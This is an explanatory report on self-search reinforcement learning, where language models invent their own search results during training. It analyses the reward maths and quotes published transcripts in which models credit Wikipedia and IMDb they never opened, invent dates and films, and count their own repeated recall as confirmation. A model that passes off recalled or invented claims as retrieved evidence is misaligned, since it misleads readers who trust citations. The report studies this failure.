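# Self-search reinforcement learning and the confusion of recalled knowledge with retrieved evidence

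## What are self-search training and the confusion it might cause?

Self-search reinforcement learning is a method for teaching a language model to use a search engine without connecting it to one. The model writes a query, writes the search results itself from what it learned in earlier training, and then answers the question. A scoring program compares that answer with a reference answer, and training favours whatever led to correct answers. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and then connected the trained models to real search engines.

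Self-search training saves money, but the model writes all the search results in its transcript itself, whereas in ordinary use they come from outside. This could make the model more likely to present its own recollections as something it looked up.

### Memory, evidence and the search loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using its weights, which are numbers set by training on a very large body of text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Retrieved evidence is text that an outside search engine, database or web page returned during the task.

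Both recalled knowledge and retrieved evidence can be wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual weaknesses of a model working from memory: its knowledge stops at a cut-off date, it lacks live and specialised information, and it is prone to hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. Retrieved pages can be noisy or irrelevant. But a retrieved passage has a source that other people can read, while a recalled fact comes without one, even though it presumably came from some document.

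A search agent is a language model that issues queries, reads results and answers over several steps. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built an early example, and many later projects copied its transcript format. The model is prompted to mark its reasoning, queries and final answer with separate tags. When it finishes a query, an ordinary program called the harness halts generation, sends the query to a retrieval system and pastes the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into the transcript, between tags labelled "information". This tagged text is the information block. The model then continues from the longer transcript and can reason, search again or answer. The loop ends when the model answers or has taken four actions.

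If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." So even in this simple design, a sentence that reads like the model's own thought can come from the harness. A reader can tell who wrote each line from the tags and the harness's code, but not from the tone.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how the search loop can help. The question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious. A comparison model trained to answer without search named Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance and received a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for Spears's birthplace, received a passage giving McComb, Mississippi, and ran one more search on McComb before answering. This example is hand-picked, but search also improved average results across seven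 question sets, where the 7-billion-parameter search model matched the reference answer exactly 43.1 percent of the time, against 27.6 percent for its counterpart without search.

### Rewarding the answer, and paying for the searches

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and an algorithm then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it:

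reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 if it does not.

This rule's formula has no term for the source of an answer, so "McComb, Mississippi" earns the same point whether the model read it in a passage, remembered it or guessed it. A careful chain of searches earns nothing if it ends in the wrong town.

One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the reward to score the individual steps. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five attempts are right, the right ones score about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8. Every token the model generated in an attempt, including its queries and reasoning, gets that attempt's score. Search-R1 uses an information mask to leave the retrieved passages out of this calculation,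 because the model did not write them.

Training by trial and error takes many attempts, and each search on a commercial search engine costs money. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a modest run of 200 training steps, with 64 questions per step and five attempts at each question. At one search per attempt, the run would need about 64,000 searches, which would cost $586.70 through a paid Google interface. Search-R1's settings (500 steps, batches of 512, up to four actions per attempt) allow for roughly a million searches, which would cost more than $9,000 at the same price. Its developers avoided this expense by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia, but that copy dated from 2018.

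More recent figures are similar in size. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, spent about $350 on search fees for only 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate the fees for two other research agents, WebExplorer and DeepDive, at more than $2,900 and $4,300. *SearchGym* (2026) puts the fees for a web-trained rival at over $500 a run. A large company could easily afford these sums, but they add up for a university group that has to repeat the run whenever it changes a setting. Live search also has other problems. Bursts of queries can hit a provider's rate limits, the web changes between runs, and Sun and colleagues object that nobody controls the quality of what a real engine returns.

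### Who writes the search results

The obvious economy is to get the search results from somewhere cheaper. Fan and colleagues sort the options by where the results come from.

In full-real search, the results come from a real engine or collection of documents. Search-R1 is the standard example. It searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, which counts as real because people outside the model wrote the passages.

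In semi-real search, such as ZeroSearch, a separate language model acts as the search engine. ZeroSearch's simulator receives a prompt that begins "You are the Google search engine" and asks for five short documents, either useful or noisy, depending on how hard the exercise should be. The prompt also includes the question and its correct answer, to make up for gaps in what the simulator can recall. Sun and colleagues put the cost of renting processors for the simulator at $17.70 to $70.80 for the same 64,000 queries. The agent in training still receives text that it did not write, but that text does not come from a real web page.

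In full-sim search, or self-search, as used in SSRL, the model under training supplies its own search results. It writes the query, opens the information block, fills it from parametric knowledge, closes it and continues, all in a single generation.

"Simulated" has another meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with these. *REDSearcher* (2026) trains its agent in a "simulated" environment made of Wikipedia text and saved results from earlier web searches. *MTA-Agent* (2026) replays stored tool outputs. If a new query is similar enough to an old one, the agent gets the old result; otherwise it gets an error message. In both cases the connection is simulated but the documents are real, so an agent that cites one of them cites a source that exists outside the model.

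### What could go wrong

Fan and colleagues kept Search-R1's transcript format so that they could later replace the model's invented results with real ones. Training a model on simulated search and then giving it a real search engine is known as sim-to-real transfer. The worry is that keeping the same format could confuse the model, because the information block has the same tags whether it holds the model's own words, as it does throughout training, or someone else's, as it does when the model uses a real engine.

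One sample transcript shows the pattern the model learns. The question was who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*. The trained model, working offline, filled its information block with three results: one beginning "According to Wikipedia", one crediting the film database IMDb, and then Wikipedia again. All three named Barbara Windsor. The model then wrote that it needed to verify this, "searched" again, and produced the same name with the same credits. The final answer matched the reference, so it would earn the full outcome reward. A reader of the transcript would count two independent sources and a follow-up check, but all the results came from one set of weights. The extra search in the Search-R1 example looks much the same, but it returned a passage the model had not written.

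The self-search prompt asks the model to supply the search results, so doing this is not in itself a malfunction. It would become a problem if the model kept doing it after self-search training. That could happen in at least three ways, illustrated below with invented examples.

An agent might credit something it remembers to a source it never retrieved. For example, it might recall that a bridge opened in 1932 and write "According to the city archive, the bridge opened in 1932", even though its transcript contains no text from the archive.

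The agent might cite a page it never opened. For example, it might end a paragraph about a painting with a link to the museum's catalogue entry when the fetch log shows no visit to that page. The fetch log is the harness's record of what the agent queried, opened and received. A citation to a page the agent didn't open is an unfetched citation, whether or not the page exists.

The agent might also lose track of what it fetched during a single task. For example, it might open two pages about a drug, add a dose from memory at step four, and write at step twelve that both pages gave the dose.

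These overlap, but they can have different causes. A model could learn to write "according to" from human text, where the phrase is common, without being confused about what it had read. A citation to a page the model never fetched can still point to a real page that supports the claim, perhaps one the model saw in its original training. Losing track of where information came from is closest to a failure of what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one generated. A model can also make the opposite mistake and later present a fact from a fetched page as common knowledge, with no citation.

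So far, the link between self-search training and any of these failures has only been inferred from the set-up. No study appears to have trained the same model with self-search and with real search and then compared how the two versions attribute their claims. The training might cause trouble because, over many thousands of attempts, it rewards the model for relying on an information block that contains only its own recall. However, this might not carry over to real search. Once a real engine is connected, the harness takes over at the end of each query, so the model no longer writes the block, and real search results may look different enough from invented ones for the model to treat them differently.

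### True statements with false sources

The confusion matters even when the answer is right, as it was with Barbara Windsor. A citation is a claim about provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from, and that claim can be false even when the sentence it supports is true.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has two documents, one of which states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have been going to answer "Berlin" anyway and then attached the document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization and sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement,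 and it had a causal effect on the statement. A citation to a page the model never fetched fails the first condition, even if the page supports the statement.

Models that never went through self-search also fail the third condition. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a citation marker as "a promise about provenance" and tests how easily models break it. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still there.

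On three Wikipedia-based question sets, between 9 and 15 percent of the citations they tested moved in this way, and on a fourth set, built from web pages, about 3 percent did. Khan and Bhuyan then ran the same test on Search-R1 and two similar agents, all trained from that same model with rewards for correct answers. Search-R1 and one of the others stayed close to the original model's rate, and the third did slightly worse. The test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. It also gave every model a fixed set of passages instead of letting the agents search, so it doesn't cover unfetched citations. Still, the results suggest that an outcome reward changes citation habits little. If a self-search model misattributes a fact, one would therefore have to know how often the same model did so before the training to tell whether the training was responsible.

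A citation is often the only part of an answer that the reader can check. It shows how old the information is, who is responsible for it and where to find more detail. If the agent in the bridge example remembered the date correctly, the reader has lost little. But the next date it recalls may be wrong, and the agent will still cite the archive for it, so the reader may not notice the error. Wallat and colleagues observe that references to nonexistent documents are fairly easy to spot, while a correct citation to a document the model did not use is hard to detect.

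Readers also give answers credit for citations they have not checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust when citations were present, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, which may have been because checking exposed bad citations or because people who already had doubts were the ones who checked. Either way, readers who never check are the most exposed to claims that a model recalled from memory but attributed to a source.

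## How does self-search training work?

Self-search training builds on two earlier findings. A language model answers factual questions better if it first writes a passage about the subject, and a second language model can replace the search engine during training. SSRL combines these findings. The model being trained writes its own passages, which take the place of search results.

### Writing a passage before answering

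In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write a background document for a question. They then gave the model that document along with the question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.9 to 28.0 percent. The same model scored 28.8 percent when it read Google results instead. On two other question sets, the model's own documents led to better scores than Google results, slightly on one and clearly on the other. The model had received no new information, so the gain had to come from knowledge it already had but didn't use when asked directly. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document is closer to the model's original training than answering a question is.

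A month later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, made a similar argument using the example of a student in a closed-book exam. The student may not know the tenth decimal of pi, but can recite the first ten and read off the last. Their method has the model recite several passages from memory, answer from each and take a majority vote. With Google's PaLM model, it raised the score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, from 20.5 to 26.5 percent. They also acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that the answering step cannot detect a factual error in the recited passage.

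Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, used invented passages more cautiously. Their system, HyDE, writes a hypothetical document that answers the query, converts it into a list of numbers representing its content, and fetches the real documents whose numbers are most similar. They warn that the hypothetical document "is unreal and may contain false details". This does limited harm because HyDE uses the invented text only to find real documents and never returns it as a result, whereas SSRL does not go on to fetch real documents.

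### A second model as the search engine

ZeroSearch brought documents invented by a language model into reinforcement learning. To build its simulated search engine, Sun, Qiao and colleagues let a model work with a real engine and had a language model judge whether each returned document contained enough information to answer the query. They then fine-tuned the simulator (trained it further) on the sorted examples. Putting the word "useful" or "noisy" in the simulator's prompt now controls the quality of the documents it writes.

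The probability of noisy documents rises over the course of training:

p(i) = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

Here, i is the current training step and m is the total number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the experiments, the probability starts at 0, reaches 0.25 halfway through training, and ends at 0.75. Most of the added difficulty therefore comes in the second half, when the agent has already learned how to search.

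Every agent used Google in the final test. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the largest simulator averaged 34.5 percent over seven question sets, compared with 32.8 percent for one trained with Google. An agent trained with the smallest simulator averaged 30.5 percent. However, these simulators had the correct answer in their prompts, so the results don't show that a model can replace a search engine using only its own memory, as SSRL requires.

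### The prompt

ZeroSearch's prompt tells the agent that it can call a search engine and that "it will return the top searched results". The SSRL prompt is nearly identical, except that it says "you should return the top searched results", which makes the model both the search engine and its user. The rest of the prompt still describes an outside search. For example, the model may answer once it needs no further "external knowledge", although none is ever available.

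The model writes the whole transcript in one go, with no harness to interrupt it, so only its own tags mark where the query ends and the "results" begin.

Fan and colleagues list a prompt with the older wording, "it will return", for a preliminary experiment without training. That experiment had no search engine connected either. The models were told to expect results from elsewhere but wrote the results themselves, so the behaviour does not depend on an explicit instruction to act as the search engine.

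### How much the models can recall

That preliminary experiment measured how many answers the models could produce from memory if they had enough attempts. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, one draws a larger number K of attempts at a question, counts the correct ones, C, and computes

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the K − C wrong ones) / (ways to choose k attempts from all K)

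and averages over the questions. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

The scores rose steeply with more attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, averaged 25.5 percent with one attempt and 67.8 percent with 1,024. The 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 13.5 to 59.4 percent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama started much higher, at 35.2 percent, but finished at 70.5 percent, only slightly ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model. The curves were regular enough for Fan and colleagues to fit them with a simple formula: the share of questions solved in k attempts is roughly exp(a·k^b), with a and b fitted separately for each model.

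The tests also included BrowseComp, a set of very hard questions meant for agents that browse the web. With enough attempts, two mid-sized models scored above the 10 percent that OpenAI's o1 achieved. This comparison favors the smaller models because they had many attempts and o1 had only one.

A high pass@k is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. Some questions in these sets have yes-or-no answers, which a model will get right within a few attempts by guessing. More importantly, picking out the right answer requires already knowing it. When Fan and colleagues scored the model's most frequent answer instead, extra attempts helped only marginally, because the model kept repeating the same wrong answers. Longer reasoning did not help either, nor did adding "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to make the model reconsider, when they compared the methods at equal amounts of generated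 text.

So the models' attempts often included the right answer, but the models could not identify it. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to address this, because it uses known answers during training to make correct attempts more likely.

### The objective

For an agent with a real search engine, the training objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

Here x is a question, y is the transcript the model writes, r is the reward, and π is the model's probability of writing that transcript. E is the average over questions and attempts, and R is information retrieved from an outside source. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from π_ref, a reference copy of the model, and β sets the penalty for this. Fan and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the penalty is mild.

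In self-search the model writes the retrieved information as well, so R becomes part of y and drops out:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Removing R is mathematically harmless, but R was the only term in the objective that represented evidence from outside the model. Without it, the objective is the same as for a model that simply answers from memory. Only the prompt and the required format make the process look like search.

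### The reward and the format check

The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference answer and whether the transcript has the right format:

| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |

A short program checks the format. The transcript must begin with a reasoning block and end with an answer block, and no block may be empty. Each query must fit on one line and have a complete information block directly after it. The program also rejects placeholder text such as "your query".

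These rules all concern the transcript's format. An information block passes if it contains any text, whether or not the text is true. The published code also appears to accept a transcript with no search in it, as long as the model reasons and then answers. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, searched less and less during training and eventually stopped searching. Fan and colleagues suspect that these models followed the instructions poorly, or that the format clashed with the one they had already learned for calling tools.

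The format reward still seems to matter. Without it, the Llama models scored lower and their responses grew much longer.

### From rewards to updates

SSRL mainly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As a formula, the score of attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, called its advantage, is

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

SSRL uses groups of five attempts. Suppose their rewards are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. The two fully correct attempts get an advantage of about +0.89, and the right answer in the wrong format gets +0.66. The wrong answers get −1.11 with the right format and −1.33 without it. Training makes the first three attempts more likely and the other two less likely, and format changes the advantages only slightly.

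Format can matter much more when no attempt is right. Suppose four attempts give wrong answers in the correct format, for a reward of 0.1 each, and the fifth gets both the answer and the format wrong, for 0. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the four correctly formatted attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth gets −2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages for questions where almost all attempts fail or almost all succeed. In SSRL, an attempt with a wrong answer can therefore get a positive advantage for following the search format. The effect is probably strongest early in training. Once the model always gets the format right, five wrong answers get identical rewards, and the group affects the update only through the drift penalty.

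GRPO isn't essential to the method. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a variant called DAPO averaged 43.3 percent, about the same as GRPO's 43.1. The older algorithm PPO reached 36.2.

### Masking the model's own words

*R1-Searcher* (2025), another early search agent, masks retrieved documents out of the training loss, as Search-R1 does, because the model did not write them. Jin and colleagues found that Search-R1 consistently did better with the mask, and in ZeroSearch it raised one model's average from 34.5 to 36.1 percent.

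This reason doesn't apply to self-search, where the model generates the documents itself. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents that a search engine returned but trains on the summaries of evidence that the model writes from them. If the rule is to train on whatever the model wrote, SSRL should train on the whole transcript. Fan and colleagues trained with and without the mask, and both Llama models did better with it. The larger one also searched more often. They think the mask keeps the model from copying the "retrieved" text and makes it reason more, but they did not test this explanation separately. The benefit also may not be general. When they trained without reference answers, using the model's own majority vote as the target, three of four models did better without the mask.

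With the mask, training never directly rewards the model for the words it puts in the information block, which should limit how much it learns to invent results. However, training does reward the reasoning that follows, including sentences such as "Based on the information, …", in which the model treats the block as something it has looked up rather than recalled. The contents of the block can also still change, because the same weights produce the queries, the reasoning and the results, and an update made because of the queries or the reasoning can affect the results too. Which of these effects is larger is an open question, since none of the experiments with the mask measured how the models attribute their claims.

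### Results without a search engine

Fan and colleagues trained their models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a single machine with eight graphics processors, and tested the models on six question sets. The self-search models had to answer from memory, while the Search-R1 and ZeroSearch models could use Google. Unlike "base" models, "instruct" models have had additional training in following instructions. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers.

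| Starting model | Self-search, from memory | ZeroSearch, with Google | Search-R1, with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.2 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 30.5 | 34.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.1 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 34.4 | 27.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 24.8 | 33.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
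| Qwen2.5-7B base | 29.0 | 37.7 | 36.2 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that self-search training consistently beats training with an external search engine, but this holds only for the Llama Instruct models. Self-search won one of four comparisons with the Llama base models and lost every comparison with Qwen, by 2.5 to 8.7 points.

Self-search training draws only on the model's memory, so its results depend on how much the model can recall. The difference between the families therefore fits the earlier sampling experiment, in which Llama recalled more facts than Qwen, even though Qwen is usually stronger in mathematics.

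Even the best-known result, an average of 43.1 for self-search against 41.5 for ZeroSearch with the larger Llama Instruct model, depends on one question set, Bamboogle. The ZeroSearch model scored higher on four of the six sets. Self-search led on MuSiQue, by 24.2 to 19.6, and on Bamboogle, by 54.4 to 40.3. Without Bamboogle, the averages would be 40.9 for self-search and 41.8 for ZeroSearch. The two Bamboogle scores may not be comparable. The self-search score corresponds to 68 correct answers out of 125, the size of the full set. No whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives 40.3 percent, but 29 out of 72 does, so the ZeroSearch model may have been tested on only part of the set.

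Self-search training clearly improves on the untrained model, but much of the improvement does not require imitating search. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.0 percent when prompted to reason step by step. Fan and colleagues also trained this model to reason and answer from memory without any search format, and it reached 38.6 percent. Self-search training scored 4.5 points higher than that. This gap is a better estimate of what the invented searches contribute, though the prompts and rewards also differed somewhat. For the smaller Llama Instruct model, the gap is 8.7 points.

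The models' memory is also limited. On 200 questions sampled from SimpleQA, a set of short, obscure factual questions, the trained Instruct models answered between 2.7 and 7.0 percent correctly without a search engine.

### Speed, and the frozen copy

Self-search training was about 5.5 times as fast as ZeroSearch on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because the model doesn't have to wait after each query for another model to write documents. Its rewards were lower at first, since it had no outside help, but they rose steadily.

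Fan and colleagues tested whether a separate copy of the same model could supply the search results. They froze this copy at its weights from before training while the other copy learned. Training collapsed after about 100 steps. The larger Llama model's average fell from 43.1 to 22.4 percent, below its 25.0 percent before training. The smaller Llama model's average fell from 35.2 to 21.9 percent, and the averages of the two Qwen models also fell heavily.

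Freezing the copy can't be the whole cause, because ZeroSearch's simulator is also frozen and works well. But that simulator was trained for the job and is given the correct answer, and the frozen copy in SSRL had neither advantage. One possible explanation is that self-search training improves the recall itself. As the model learns to write better queries, the answers it writes into the information block also improve, even though the mask excludes them from the loss. A frozen copy can't improve in this way. Fan and colleagues did not check whether the quality of the invented results rose during training, so this remains a guess. If it is right, self-search training teaches a model when to search and what to ask, and also makes it better at producing the text that a search engine would normally supply.

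### Later work

Several projects from 2026 pursue the same savings or the same use of memory, but tie the process to real documents. *SearchGym* builds its practice environment from a checked collection of facts, on the grounds that search results simulated by a language model are often not good enough for long, complex tasks. *MTA-Agent*, which replays stored results, did better than a version trained with real tool calls, but that version trained on different question sets, which may explain part of the gap. *RING* trains a model to search its own memory, but rewards it for reproducing passages from a known collection. *SAAS* uses memory to decide when a search is worthwhile. During training, the model attempts each question with and without a search engine, and comparing the attempts shows whether it needed the search.

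*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor in spirit, a system designed to keep recalled knowledge and retrieved evidence separate. For each query, a search engine returns passages from Wikipedia, and the model separately writes down what it remembers. It sees only the query when it does this, so its earlier reasoning can't influence what it recalls. Both texts then enter the transcript, labeled as "internal" or "external" information. The model states which source its answer relies on, and it earns an extra reward if the answer matches the text from that source.

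Huang and colleagues used a language model to judge how often agents reasoned from facts that did not appear in their information blocks, which they call evidence fabrication. The rate was 16.1 percent for Search-R1, 6.8 percent with the labelled sources alone, and 4.1 percent with both the labelled sources and the extra reward. Search-R1 trains with real retrieved passages, so an agent can develop this habit without practising self-search.

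The improvement is hard to interpret because the judge checked whether the reasoning depended on facts in the information block, which in SOAR also contains the model's own recollections. A remembered fact that would count as fabrication in Search-R1 can therefore count as grounded in SOAR because the model wrote it down first. Similarly, if the recalled text and the retrieved text both contain the answer, the model can earn the extra reward by naming either one, regardless of which it used.

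## Does the training reward care whether the invented search results are true?

The SSRL reward depends on the final answer and the arrangement of the tags. As long as an information block contains some text, its content doesn't directly affect the score, even if it is false. A false search result can still lower the reward indirectly by leading the model to a wrong answer, so how strongly training discourages false results depends on how often this happens.

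### The same score for true and false results

For a transcript in the correct format, the SSRL reward reduces to a short formula:

reward = 0.1 + 0.9 × c

Here, c is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose two transcripts in the correct format both conclude that a bridge opened in 1932, which is the reference answer. The information block in one contains an accurate history of the bridge, while the block in the other quotes a newspaper report that never existed. Both transcripts earn a reward of 1, and both would earn 0.1 if the reference answer were 1934.

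The scoring program cannot check whether the invented search results are true, because it has no documents to compare them with. A reward can include such a comparison. *RING*, for example, gives credit only when the recalled text exactly matches text in a stored collection.

The full training objective also includes the drift penalty, which does depend on wording. But this penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, which can be wrong too. If the reference copy already gives a false birth date a high probability, repeating that date adds almost nothing to the penalty.

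Search-R1's outcome reward also doesn't measure whether the search results are true. However, a retrieval system supplies those results, and the model can influence them only through its queries. A self-search model writes both the search results and the answer, and the reward scores only the answer.

### Checking the published transcripts

Fan and colleagues print sample transcripts in an appendix. Five show models answering from memory after standard self-search training, three from the 3-billion-parameter Llama and two from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Others show models that had received only a prompt. The table compares some claims in the information blocks with the facts.

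| Model | Claim in the information block | Fact | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, after self-search training | *Dictyosperma* belongs to the asparagus family | It is a palm | Right |
| Llama, after self-search training | Barbara Windsor plays the mouse in the 2010 *Alice in Wonderland* | She voices the Dormouse | Right |
| Qwen2.5, after self-search training | Aryeh Ben-Eliezer's birth date is 15 October 1937 | 16 December 1913 | Right |
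| Qwen2.5, after self-search training | Jason Pociask's birth date is 19 July 1971 | 9 February 1983 | Right |
| Qwen3, prompt only | Andrzej Munk directed films in 1975 and 2015 | Munk died in 1961 | Wrong |
| Qwen3, prompt only | Andrzej Wajda directed *Polish-Russian War* | Xawery Żuławski directed it | Wrong |
| Unnamed model, prompt only | Scott Derrickson is Canadian | He is American, from Denver | Wrong |

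The two birth dates come from a question about whether Ben-Eliezer, an Israeli politician, or Pociask, an American football player, is older. The model's date is wrong by almost 24 years for Ben-Eliezer and by more than 11 years for Pociask. Its date for Ben-Eliezer would have made him 11 years old when he entered the Israeli parliament in 1949. But the false dates happen to be in the right order, so the model's answer matches the reference answer and would earn the full reward.

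In the same transcript, the model queries Ben-Eliezer's birth year again, writes the same date into a second information block, and concludes that "we can now definitively state" who is older. The repeated query is hardly an independent check, because the first result was already in the transcript and the model could copy the date from it. The model did not look up Pociask again.

The *Dictyosperma* question is whether two plant names both refer to a genus, the level of classification above species. The trained Llama model puts *Dictyosperma* in the wrong family, but the correct answer is still "Yes" because the family doesn't affect whether the plant is a genus.

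In the *Alice in Wonderland* transcript described earlier, the main problem is that the model credits Wikipedia and IMDb without having visited either. Barbara Windsor did voice the Dormouse in Tim Burton's 2010 film, although the question did not say which film it meant, and Dudley Moore played the part in a 1972 version. Wikipedia and IMDb may well list Windsor in the role, in which case a reader who checked would find support for the answer and no sign that the model had never looked.

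This is the only one of the five transcripts from trained models that names a source. Five examples, presumably chosen as illustrations, can't show how often models name sources or whether self-search training made them do it more often.

The other two transcripts from trained models show how a model's own repetition can look like agreement between sources. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the Llama model lists three results that all name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, two of them word-for-word identical. When asked when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl, the Qwen2.5 model writes a result saying both that the team has not won since 1980 and that its last win was in 2017. The model then treats this result as confirmation of 2017, which is one of the reference answers.

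### The same habit before training

The transcripts from models without self-search training also contain invented results. The clearest example comes from a question about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Fan and colleagues gave the question to Qwen3-32B twice, once with its extended reasoning mode on and once with it off.

With the mode on, the model first wrote that it didn't "remember any film specifically called" that title and considered whether the film might have another name in English. It then wrote a query and filled the information block with three films, including years and directors, but none of its earlier doubt. The block lists Andrzej Munk as the director of two of the films, dated 14 and 54 years after his death. One of them, *Bitwa Warszawska*, has the title of a real film, but Jerzy Hoffman directed that film, and it came out in 2011.

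The model next generated a query for the name of Munk's mother, wrote a short biography of her, and gave her supposed name as the answer. With reasoning mode off, it named a different director, Andrzej Wajda, and a different mother. The correct answer is the actress Małgorzata Braunek, whose son Xawery Żuławski directed the film.

Any effect of self-search training on this habit would have to come on top of what a prompt alone can produce.

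The transcript also includes one unsuccessful search, for another director's mother, where the result the model wrote began "Limited information found". A model can therefore write a search result that reports little or nothing, but this example doesn't show whether the reward encourages it to do so.

### Five attempts at one question

GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question. The table shows how it could score five attempts at the question about Ben-Eliezer and Pociask. Attempt B uses the false dates from the published transcript, and the other four are made up for illustration.

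| Attempt | Information block | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both true birth dates | Ben-Eliezer | 1 | +1.22 |
| B | False dates, 1937 and 1971 | Ben-Eliezer | 1 | +1.22 |
| C | False dates that make Pociask older | Pociask | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| D | "No reliable information found" | I don't know | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| E | Same as C, but with a closing tag missing | Pociask | 0 | −0.96 |

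The mean reward is 0.44 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the advantage of attempt B is (1 − 0.44) / 0.46, or about +1.22, the same as for attempt A. The model gets no extra reward for the true dates. If it usually recalls the wrong date, most of its rewarded attempts will contain the wrong date.

Attempt D contains no false statement, but it gets the same negative advantage as attempt C, which invents two dates and gives the wrong answer. Training would make C and D less likely and attempt B, which contains two false dates, more likely.

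D loses reward because it declines to answer, not because it admits finding nothing. If the model had written that it found nothing and then guessed "Ben-Eliezer", it would have earned 1, and its advantage would have risen from −0.74 to +0.81. With only two people to choose from, a guess has an even chance of being right, while "I don't know" never matches the reference. This training therefore encourages the model to answer every question, whatever its information block contains.

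The model would do even worse if it left the information block empty. A real search engine sometimes returns nothing, but SSRL's format check rejects an empty block. If attempt D had an empty block, its reward would fall to 0 and its advantage would be about −0.88, compared with −0.67 for the false dates in attempt C. The format check seems to allow the model to skip searching, but once the model has written a query, it has to put something in the block.

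### What the information mask leaves out

SSRL's information mask excludes the invented results from the training loss, which might seem to solve the problem. To see how far it does, it helps to look at how training uses each token. Leaving aside the drift penalty and a limit on the size of each update, an attempt changes the model's weights roughly in proportion to

Σ_t m_t × A × ∇ log π(token t | everything before it)

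The sum runs over all tokens in the attempt, and A is the attempt's advantage. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make a token more probable in its context. The mask m_t is 0 for tokens inside an information block and 1 for all others.

In attempt B, the false-date tokens inside the information block contribute nothing to the sum, even though the final answer was right. Without the mask, training would directly make those tokens more likely.

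But the model can repeat the same falsehood outside the block. In the published transcript, the reasoning after the first block gives 1937 as Ben-Eliezer's birth year and 1971 as Pociask's. The mask does not cover these tokens, so if this were a training attempt with a positive advantage, the update would directly make both false years more likely in that context.

The update would also reinforce how the model uses the block, because each token's probability depends on everything before it, including the masked text. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write a confident conclusion after invented results. It would also favour the second query about Ben-Eliezer and the sentence that treats its result as confirmation. Relying on the block this way would often be reasonable if a search engine had filled it.

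Because one set of weights produces the whole transcript, these updates can also make later invented results more or less accurate. The larger Llama model searched more often with the mask, so it wrote more invented results, even though none of them entered the loss directly.

### Does self-search reduce hallucination?

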